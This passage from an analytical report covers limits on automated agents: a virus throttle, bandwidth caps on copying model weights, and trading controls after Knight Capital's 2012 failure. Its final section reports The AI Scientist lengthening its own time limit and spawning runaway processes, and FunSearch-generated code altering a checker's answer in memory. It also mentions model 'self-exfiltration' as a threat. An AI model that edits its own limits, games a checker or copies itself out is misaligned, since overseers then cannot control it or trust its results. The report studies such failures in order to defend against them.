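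The demonstration was scripted. CoAX posted the version shown on 21 September 2000 with a narration script, and the observer agents stood in for the Dartmouth College agents that the story called for. Such a demonstration can show that the parts work together. A guard could read Aroma's meters, a policy change could reach the virtual machine while the agent was running, and the lower limit could take effect without anyone killing the agent, none of which was possible in ordinary Java.

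The demonstration cannot show how well the sentinel would recognize an attack its designers had not planned. The same team wrote the attack and built the defence, and a continuous flood of writes is about the easiest kind of abuse to detect. Judging the sentinel would require knowing how often it missed attacks, how often it restricted honest agents with a lot of work to do, and how long it took to respond. Allsopp and colleagues report that the attack was "automatically detected and thwarted", which describes the outcome but doesn't measure any of these.

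### Automatic or human-approved changes

The two versions of the demonstration differ most in how long they take to lower the limit. In a made-up example, GAO is at first allowed to write 1,000 bytes per millisecond, or 1 MB per second. The sentinel takes 10 seconds to detect the flood, and the new policy lowers the limit to 10 bytes per millisecond. If the change is automatic, GAO writes 10 MB before it takes effect and about 46 MB over the hour. If an administrator needs five minutes to approve the change, GAO writes 310 MB before it takes effect and about 343 MB over the hour. Without the change, it would write 3,600 MB.

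Lowering the rate only slows the harm. At 10 bytes per millisecond, GAO still writes 864 MB a day, which could eventually fill a small disk. A quantity limit of 100 MB on GAO's disk space would prevent this. GAO would reach the limit after 100 seconds while the administrator is still deciding, or after about two and a half hours if the sentinel lowers the rate automatically, and Aroma would then refuse further writes. For DAO, the number of bytes matters less than how long the flood lasts, because a sensor agent that is starved for five minutes may miss the events it was meant to detect.

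A human administrator is slower but can consider things that the meters do not record. GAO's writes might have surged because Agadez had started to move its forces, in which case restricting the agent would hide information the coalition needed. An attacker could also exploit an automatic rule. If a hostile agent can increase a neighbour's workload by sending it many requests, the sentinel may restrict the neighbour.

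Approval matters more when a change is harder to reverse. Lowering the rate only slows a legitimate agent, and an administrator can quickly restore the old rate, so there is a good case for making the first cut automatically. Removing the agent from the platform does more damage if the alarm was false, and the lower rate has already made that decision less urgent.

Neither version helps against an agent that stays just below the level at which the sentinel reacts, so the original limits have to be low enough that such an agent doesn't seriously disrupt the programs running alongside it, even if nobody changes the limits.

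## Limits on outgoing traffic: the virus throttle and caps on copying model weights

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol measured how quickly a guard could stop a hostile program, which the Binni demonstration had not done. Their guard, called a virus throttle, slowed down worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed the throttle, and Twycross and Williamson then built it and tested it on real worms in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). They treated a worm as an autonomous agent and looked at how it behaves, whereas most antivirus software looked for known pieces of code. More recently, the AI company Anthropic has limited outgoing traffic to make its models harder to steal.

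### Limiting connections to new machines

Antivirus software of the time mostly recognized a worm by its signature, a distinctive part of its code. Specialists had to write a signature for each new worm, and the worm could spread until they finished. While Twycross and Williamson were completing their paper, the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

Williamson's throttle works without a signature because infected machines connect to other machines differently from normal ones. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can, while a normal machine mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently and often contacts no more than one new machine per second.

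The throttle checks every outgoing request to open a connection:

1. It keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted. If the request is for a machine on the list, it goes out immediately.
2. If the machine is not on the list but the list has a free place, the throttle adds it and lets the request out.
3. If the list is full, the request joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same machine. That machine replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest machine to free a place.
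5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections.

A computer that has just started can contact five new machines at once, because its list is empty. After that, the first four steps work like a token bucket that holds one token and gains one per second. Only connections to new machines use up tokens, so a browser can open fifty connections to the same website without delay. If a program tries to contact eight new machines at once, the first request goes out immediately and the last one up to seven seconds later.

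### The queue as a limit and an alarm

The queue enforces the limit by holding requests back, and its length also shows how far a program's demands exceed the limit. A short burst of legitimate activity produces a short queue that soon empties. A worm keeps adding requests faster than the throttle releases them. If a program attempts s new connections per second, the queue grows by s − 1 per second and reaches 100 after about

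100 / (s − 1) seconds

At 20 attempts per second, the throttle halts the worm after about 5.3 seconds, when it has reached about five machines. At two attempts per second, the throttle takes 100 seconds and the worm reaches about 100 machines. The throttle therefore stops faster worms sooner, without anyone having to watch. In most of the systems described so far, the stopping time depended on how long a person took to notice and respond.

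The queue also makes it less of a problem when legitimate programs exceed their limits. The throttle only delays a program that exceeds its limit once, and halts it only if it builds up a large backlog. Twycross and Williamson set the halting threshold at 100 queued requests after observing a range of users, whose queues rarely held more than a handful.

A worm that attempts at most one new connection per second never builds up a queue, so it could contact up to 86,400 machines a day without triggering the halt. That is still far slower than the worms the throttle was meant for, and the slower spread gives antivirus companies more time to write a signature. Twycross and Williamson recommend using throttling and signatures together.

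### How quickly it stopped real worms

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle on an isolated network, using the real worm Nimda-D and a test worm whose speed they could set. The test worm could only spread to machines that already had its software installed, so it was safe to run. They also tried a version of the throttle for the kind of traffic that Slammer used. Their results include:

| Program | Attempts per second | Time to halt | Connections allowed |
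|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| Nimda-D | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The throttle stopped the slower test worms in about the time the formula predicts, but it stopped the fastest worms much sooner. At 120 attempts per second, Nimda should have needed about 0.84 seconds to fill the queue. Even at the roughly 200 attempts per second given in the paper's text, it would have needed half a second. The worms most likely sent their requests in bursts, so a hundred could arrive much sooner than the average rate would suggest.

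The test conditions favoured the throttle in one respect. It ran in the Linux system on each computer, while the worms infected a copy of Windows running in a virtual machine on top of Linux, so they could not easily tamper with the throttle. On an ordinary computer, the worm and the throttle would share an operating system, and a worm that took full control of it could interfere with the throttle.

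Early evidence suggests that the throttle interferes little with ordinary use. Researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no network problems, and early results from a larger trial at a shared gateway were similar. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle, which passed most of it without delay and flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm. But one company's network in 2003 may not represent other networks. Some programs, such as mail servers, normally contact many new machines and might need a higher limit. A worm on a mail server could then spread faster.

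### When only some machines have the throttle

The throttle does not stop a worm from infecting the machine it runs on. It only stops that machine from infecting others, so its effect on an epidemic depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines, repeating the test ten times for each level of deployment:

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic |
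|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Full |
| 25% | Little change | About 25% lower |
| 50% | Little change | More than 50% lower |
| 75% | About half the machines in the same time, and not all 16 after 70 minutes | About 90% lower |
| 100% | No spread | Quickly falls to zero |

Partial deployment reduced traffic much more than it reduced infections. With the throttle on half the machines, the worm reached the other half almost as easily as before. The reduction in traffic is still useful, because Nimda's connection requests had overwhelmed routers and firewalls, harming even networks with no infected machines.

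A network of 16 machines is too small to show how an epidemic grows, since the number of infected machines can double only four times. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) studied larger outbreaks and found that limits on individual hosts slow a worm only in proportion to the number of hosts that have them. In a simple model, if a fraction p of machines have a perfect throttle, only the remaining 1 − p pass the worm on, so the epidemic takes roughly 1 / (1 − p) times as long to reach a given size.

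A worm that doubles every ten minutes grows from one machine to about a million in 20 doublings, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. The same growth takes 6 hours and 40 minutes if half the machines have the throttle, about 33 hours if 90% have it, and about two weeks if 99% do. Most of the benefit comes from the last few machines to get the throttle, which are also the hardest to reach. Owners have little reason to install it, because they put up with the delays while other people get the protection.

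A quantity limit could end the epidemic, not just slow it. Suppose one address in 10,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, the worm picks addresses at random, and every machine may contact at most 5,000 new addresses before somebody checks it. Each infected machine then infects half a machine on average, so the outbreak dies out. With only the throttle's limit of one new machine per second, a slow worm would pass 5,000 contacts in less than an hour and a half. The quantity limit would still need to cover nearly every machine, because an uncovered machine could keep infecting others indefinitely.

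### Where to put the limit

Wong and colleagues found that limits were much more effective at backbone routers, which carry traffic between networks. A limit there slowed the worm about as much as limits on every host whose traffic the router carried. The result held even when people patched vulnerable machines and cleaned infected ones during the outbreak. The operator of one router can therefore protect others from thousands of machines without persuading each owner to install anything.

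*Virus throttling instant messaging* likewise proposes putting the throttle on the messaging server, where it would be relatively easy to add. It uses contact lists from a messaging network's users to estimate how a worm would spread, and finds that throttling would greatly reduce the worm's effects.

A central limit on a backbone router cannot stop machines on the same local network from infecting each other, because their traffic never reaches the router. The router also has to track each machine separately, because a worm on one machine could fill a shared queue and cut off the others. Twycross and Williamson's software keeps a separate list and queue for each source address, so it can run on a gateway as well as on a single computer.

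A limit on outgoing traffic therefore works best at a point that all the traffic has to pass through, where the operator has a reason to install the limit. The internet has few such points. A data centre is easier to cover because its owner controls the exits and has something to lose if data leaves.

### Slowing the theft of a model

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Somebody who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls meant to prevent this, introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. They include "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. Anthropic considered the bandwidth controls preliminary and more experimental than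 the others, many of which followed established practice.

The limit works because weights are large. A thief can copy a password or a customer list in a fraction of a second, so a rate limit does little to protect them. Copying a model's weights takes much longer, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, because of this size, a limit on outgoing traffic gives the defender more time to respond. If the company's security systems detect unusual bandwidth use, they can block the traffic before the copy is complete.

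The minimum time for a copy is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 27.8 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22.2 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |

These limits are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its own. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", so the last column may be closer to a real case.

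Like the virus throttle, the limit does not depend on recognizing the attacker, so it slows a criminal with a stolen password, a dishonest employee and an AI agent in the same way. One form of sabotage that Anthropic analyses in the Risk Report is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

### Responding before the copy is complete

A thief with half of a model's weights probably does not have a working model, so most of the harm comes from completing the copy. The first section's bound on harm assumed instead that each action adds to the total. Here, the owner mainly needs to stop the transfer before it finishes, so the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the transfer must be less than the total size of the weights.

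Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 100 megabits per second, so a full copy takes about 22 hours. A thief starts copying on a Friday evening, and an alarm goes off an hour later. If an engineer on call cuts the connection within two hours of the alarm, the thief has at most 135 gigabytes, less than a seventh of the weights. If nobody reads the alarm until Monday morning, the thief has had the complete copy since Saturday, and the limit has only delayed the theft, even though it worked as intended.

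The owner can also calculate the limit from the response time. If an alarm might go unanswered for a 60-hour weekend, the limit for 1 terabyte has to be below about 37 megabits per second. If someone always stops the transfer within an hour of its start, the limit can be as high as 2.2 gigabits per second. The owner would want to set the limit well below these figures, because detection may take longer than expected and the thief may have started before anything looked unusual.

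Blocking suspicious traffic automatically would greatly shorten the stopping time, as it did with the virus throttle. But a false alarm could cut off paying customers, whereas one in the throttle cut off only a single computer. A company may therefore prefer to have a person confirm each block, which is safe only if the limit leaves that person enough time to act.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before detection. It did not claim that they were already that low.

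### Legitimate traffic

A limit on outgoing traffic from a data centre that serves an AI model has to leave room for the answers sent to users. A hypothetical service that produces 10 million tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, sends 320 megabits per second. A single limit on all outgoing traffic could not be lower than this, and at that rate a terabyte takes only about seven hours to leave. Legitimate traffic also varies with the time of day and the number of users, which makes unusual traffic harder to spot.

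The owner can do better by measuring different kinds of traffic separately and giving each its own limit. The systems that store weights may need to send very little data, even if the service as a whole sends a lot. Setting separate limits requires knowing what data leaves each system and why. Anthropic reports that it had to learn this when it introduced its limits, and that doing so improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Twycross and Williamson likewise had to study normal traffic before choosing a limit for the throttle.

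A company may legitimately need to move a new model's weights to another data centre, or to a cloud provider that will run the model for customers. Raising the general limit to allow these transfers would weaken protection the rest of the time. A temporary exception that needs approval is safer. Anthropic already requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. In 2025 it was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its security controls in general.

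### From slower networks to isolated ones

By February 2026, Anthropic was listing the bandwidth controls first among its notable protections for model weights. The Risk Report claims only that they make copying the weights slower and easier to detect. It does not give the limits, the usual response time or any test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company would stop a transfer in time. There are good reasons to keep some of these details from attackers, but without them the public evidence is much weaker than for the virus throttle, whose designers published how long it took to stop each worm.

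The controls belong to a security programme meant to protect against most attackers outside governments and against insiders with little access. The Risk Report excludes state attackers with advanced methods and insiders with continuing access to the weights, because protecting against them would take more security than Anthropic had achieved. According to a post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks was the biggest reason for changes in the company's next Risk Report, including changes to its appendix on the security of weights.

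The strictest limit is to allow no outgoing traffic. In 2025, Anthropic described bandwidth controls as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which are disconnected from outside networks. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and was using them to measure how much isolation would slow down its staff. It had concentrated on this slowdown and had not added matching physical security. It also planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future".

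A model that serves customers has to send them its answers, so even a well-isolated system needs an outgoing connection. The fewer kinds of data that connection has to carry, the lower its limit can be and the easier it is to notice any other data leaving.

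## Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

Anthropic chose its own bandwidth limits, but the law requires firms that trade shares by computer to limit their programs and to make somebody responsible for the limits. Trading programs send orders much faster than people can review them, so a faulty one can do a lot of damage before anyone works out what is wrong. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, built up more than $6 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, even though the American rule requiring limits had already applied to it for a year.

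### How the program lost count

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program, SMARS, was a router that received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to the exchanges.

An old feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, had a quantity limit. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the total reached the number the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that Power Peg now had no limit.

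In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades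 a second.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half the trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight put trades that it could not match to an unfilled customer order into its 33 Account. This account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the total of shares owned and shares sold short. The position grew far beyond $2 million, but SMARS kept trading because Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control.

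The limit therefore depended on people noticing that the account had exceeded it. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, so anyone watching had to know each account's limit already. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had certain strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. The router capped the price of each order, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped SMARS from repeating an order at an ordinary price.

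Knight also missed a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A different set of orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered the messages, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the disaster.

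Senior employees saw the positions building up when the market opened, so detection took up little of the 45 minutes needed to stop the faulty trading. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

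Knight had had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only that exact problem and not asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Over the 45 minutes, Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. These averages give a rough estimate of how much different limits and stopping times would have saved. The $100 million limit and the two shorter stopping times are illustrative.

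| What stops the orders | Time | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person, after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| A person, after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

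The estimates probably understate the benefit of stopping early. Removing the new code spread the fault to seven more servers, so the positions may have grown faster towards the end. Large positions are also harder to sell without moving the price, so the last billion dollars of shares probably cost Knight more than the first.

The figures for automatic limits hold only if the meter counts every order immediately. Knight's position limits did not count orders that it had sent but not yet completed. At Knight's average pace, a meter running one minute behind would let another $148 million of positions build up after the program had reached its limit.

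The $2 million limit might also have been too low for an automatic stop. The estimate assumes that the 33 Account started the day empty and received all the unwanted positions. In practice, the account held several kinds of positions, and SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so stopping SMARS whenever one account passed $2 million could have interrupted a lot of legitimate business. A higher, firm-wide limit would have been less disruptive, and even the $100 million limit would have prevented about 98% of the estimated loss.

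Knight could still lose money after SMARS stopped, because it owned billions of dollars of shares whose prices could fall further before it sold them. The simple bound on harm from the first section also omits this risk, since it treats harm as ending when the agent halts. A lower position limit reduces this risk too.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which might have been a better control than a dollar limit. If the router had already bought all 500 shares of a customer's order, any further purchase for that customer was an error. This check could have stopped Power Peg almost immediately without restricting the router's normal business.

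### The American rule

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* required Knight to have such controls. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, with a later deadline for some requirements. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, for customers or with their own money. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, makes clear that the rule also covers brokers that give customers direct access to the market.

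The broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer past a credit threshold or the broker past a capital threshold. These thresholds are aggregate limits, so a broker can't comply just by giving each trading desk its own limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. PMON could not satisfy these requirements because it measured positions only after the trades.

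The rule requires the broker to manage the controls directly and exclusively, with limited exceptions. A customer cannot set the limits on how much its own program may trade. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker could assign specific regulatory controls by contract to a customer that was also a broker, but only if the customer was better placed to apply them and was not trading for its own account. Brokers may also use risk-management tools from independent companies.

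At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's first review listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they did not notice that a control was missing. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that its controls complied.

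Knight settled the case for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's losses in the accident, so it added little to the firm's own reasons for caution. A stronger argument for the rule is that it also protects other investors, who did not choose Knight's limits and could not see them.

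The rule lets brokers set the amount of each limit and requires controls to be "reasonably designed". This makes sense for firms of very different sizes, but it makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a limit is missing or too high. As with duties in KAoS, a regulator cannot stop a firm from omitting a cap, and can only look for the omission in inspections or punish it afterwards.

### The European rules

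The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set limits on a trading algorithm before it starts using it. The limits cover the number of financial instruments and markets the algorithm trades in, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it takes. They are meant to be cautious at first, while staff watch the new program closely.

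The firm must then check every order before sending it. It needs limits on each order's price, value and size, and on the number of messages it sends to submit, change or cancel orders. Many of the remaining requirements address weaknesses that Knight had in 2012:

| Knight's weakness | European requirement |
|---|---|
| Position limits ignored outstanding orders | Count every order towards the pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends it |
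| PMON raised no automatic alerts | Raise real-time alerts within five seconds |
| PMON fell behind in heavy trading | Test systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months |
| Nobody reviewed the installation | Have a designated person review each material change beforehand |
| Staff had no procedure for halting SMARS | Make arrangements for shutting down algorithms, and test them every year |

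The regulation also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the trading system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on, however long that takes. If a firm allowed 10,000 repetitions, a program trading at Knight's average pace would reach the limit in about seven seconds.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. To cancel selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight lacked this kind of information about the positions in its 33 Account. Cancelling orders cannot reverse completed trades, and a program that is still running could send new orders a moment later. The firm therefore also needs to shut down the program, which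 the regulation treats separately.

The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor the trading in real time, and so must a risk-control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Regulators and markets must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must also employ enough people with the necessary skills.

The five-second alert limits only the time taken to detect a problem, which is just part of the time needed to stop a program. At Knight's average pace, a program would build up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. If staff then took five minutes to shut it down, the cost would rise to about $52 million. The regulation requires a response "as soon as possible" but sets no specific deadline for it.

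Every year, the firm must assess its own systems and produce a validation report. Its risk-management staff write the report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any weaknesses it finds. The process involves more people than the American certificate does, but all of them work for the firm.

### What supervisors have found since

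Both rules appear to be unchanged as of late 2026, and regulators have concentrated on how firms apply them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) found that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and had not documented their reasons for choosing them, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

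Britain, which kept the European rules after leaving the EU, has had similar problems. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* describes an August 2025 review in which the Financial Conduct Authority introduced no new rules but warned firms to expect continued scrutiny. CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their duties but varied significantly in how well they complied.

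In the EU, a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022 led to a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then issued non-binding guidance. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices were inconsistent and not always robust.

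Some of ESMA's guidance closely fits Knight's accident. ESMA expects firms to check the total of an algorithm's child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. Checking each child order separately isn't enough, because a program can send thousands of small orders that each look normal. ESMA also treats a program that divides orders automatically as algorithmic trading, so a firm could not avoid the rules by calling such a program just a router. The rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if an algorithm has set the order's price, size or timing.

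ESMA also says that firms using AI to decide when to trade should set limits that take into account the full range of signals the AI might produce, including signals from systems whose output varies unpredictably. These firms should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a major, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so these duties still come mainly from the trading rules.

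### When a limit blocks a legitimate trade

The main objection to automatic stops is that they can themselves cause losses. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares in one market and plans to sell the same amount in another at a slightly higher price. If a limit blocks the sale after the purchase, the firm is left with shares it did not intend to keep, and a 5% fall in their price would cost it $500,000. Stopping a program can also hurt other traders, especially those who rely on the firm to keep offering to buy and sell.

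Some of this risk comes from limits on the wrong quantity. A cap on the value of orders might stop a firm from selling shares it needs to get rid of, whereas a cap on the resulting position would allow the sale because it reduces the position. A cap on messages is especially awkward because cancelling an order also takes a message. A program that has used up its allowance could be unable to cancel its own orders, so the firm's emergency cancellation should not depend on that allowance.

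The European rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to adjust their market and credit limits for changes in prices and liquidity. They also allow a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk-management staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it, so the trader cannot simply raise the limit.

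To make such emergencies less common, ESMA strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader when an order approaches a limit. The trader can override the warning, preferably by re-entering the details so that the override is deliberate. "Hard blocks" apply at a higher level, and traders may not override them or avoid them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to a hard block should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. If the firm in the earlier example had a warning at 80% of its position limit, it could check before buying that it had enough room to complete both trades.

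A strict procedure for exceptions takes time, which may be expensive when prices are moving quickly. Firms therefore have a reason to set hard limits so high that they almost never reach them, which provides little protection. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they review its level. A limit that has never blocked an order might be well chosen or far too high, and testing helps firms tell which. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before using them, after major changes to the algorithms that contain them, and after any incident suggesting that the controls have failed.

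American brokers also change limits during the trading day. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* advises them to document these changes. Without a record, a reviewer could not tell whether a broker raised a customer's limit after checking that the customer could afford the trades or just because the customer had reached it.

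## The AI Scientist: a time limit the program could edit

Knight Capital had a position limit that no automatic control enforced. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported a different weakness. Its research system had run into a time limit and tried to change it.

Sakana AI announced the system, The AI Scientist, on 13 August, according to NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024). Its developers wanted it to do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper without human help. As Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Scientist*, a person supplies a template, a small working experiment such as code that trains a simple language model on Shakespeare. A large language model proposes research ideas, and Aider, a coding assistant that also uses a language model, edits the template's code to test them. The system then runs the code. If the code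 fails or takes too long, the system sends the error to Aider, which can fix the code and try again up to four times. Each idea can involve up to five experiments. The system could write hundreds of papers in a week, at less than $15 each.

In one run, Aider's edits made the experiment start itself again, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until somebody intervened. In another, the edited code saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Sometimes, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to lengthen the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four.

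Lu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated the generated code from the rest of the computer. They recommended running the system in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. In the 2026 account, the system's developers say the same experiments ran in a "controlled sandbox". The earlier description is more convincing, because a sandbox with process and storage limits would have prevented two of the three problems.

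The freedom to edit code also helped. In one template, the researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the mistake. But a system whose job is to get the code to finish can treat a time limit as another error to fix, much like a missing folder.

### Removing a restriction or fixing an error

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Mowshowitz (2024) interpreted the incidents as an AI system removing its own restrictions to get more computing time, storage and copies of itself. He connected them with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to acquire the same things, such as computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. He considered this example harmless but thought it foreshadowed real problems.

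A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who writes as nostalgebraist, examined the code that Sakana AI had released and disagreed. Aider edits a file called experiment.py, and a separate program, called the harness, runs it. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which Aider cannot edit, but Sakana AI's screenshot shows a change to experiment.py. Nostalgebraist concluded that an earlier version probably had a time limit in experiment.py, among the code that Aider was supposed to edit. Nothing in the released instructions mentioned the limit or prohibited changing it.

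He had a similar explanation for the relaunching. According to the instructions, "we will run the command" after each change, and the model's change must use that command format. A model could easily misread this as a request to put the command in the code. The model's note on the edit gives the purpose as starting the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. To nostalgebraist, the terabyte of checkpoints was just bad programming, since saving so many copies did nothing for the experiment.

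Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, argued that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. When the error is that the program ran out of time, removing the limit is an obvious answer.

Nostalgebraist and Koppel have the stronger case about motive. The model had no known rule to break, and the system had prompted it to make the error go away. Sakana AI's statement that the system modified "its own execution script" therefore probably overstates what happened. Some doubt remains because nostalgebraist could not match the screenshots to the published logs, and the earlier code may have contained a warning he never saw.

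Mowshowitz is right that the program's ability to change its own time limit is a practical problem, since the limit was there to restrain it. Another commenter, who compared the model to a junior engineer lengthening a timeout to make a failing test pass, added that the reason hardly matters if the limit is removed anyway. The innocent explanation even makes the problem more common, because any coding agent might treat a limit as a bug, while few systems may remove one out of a desire for more resources.

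The motive affects which remedies would work. An instruction not to change the time limit might have been enough if the model misunderstood its task, but it would not reliably stop a hijacked agent or one that ignores the instruction while trying to fix an error.

### Inside or outside the agent's reach

An agent can get around a limit written in a file that it may change. A Telescript agent could not raise its own limits, and a separate engine enforced them. The AI Scientist's time limit apparently had neither protection.

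Moving the limit to another file may not be enough. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an automatic checker scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told them that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. The generated code could do this only because it had access to the checker's memory. A counter or timer that runs in the same process as an agent's code has the same weakness, even if the agent cannot edit the file that defines it.

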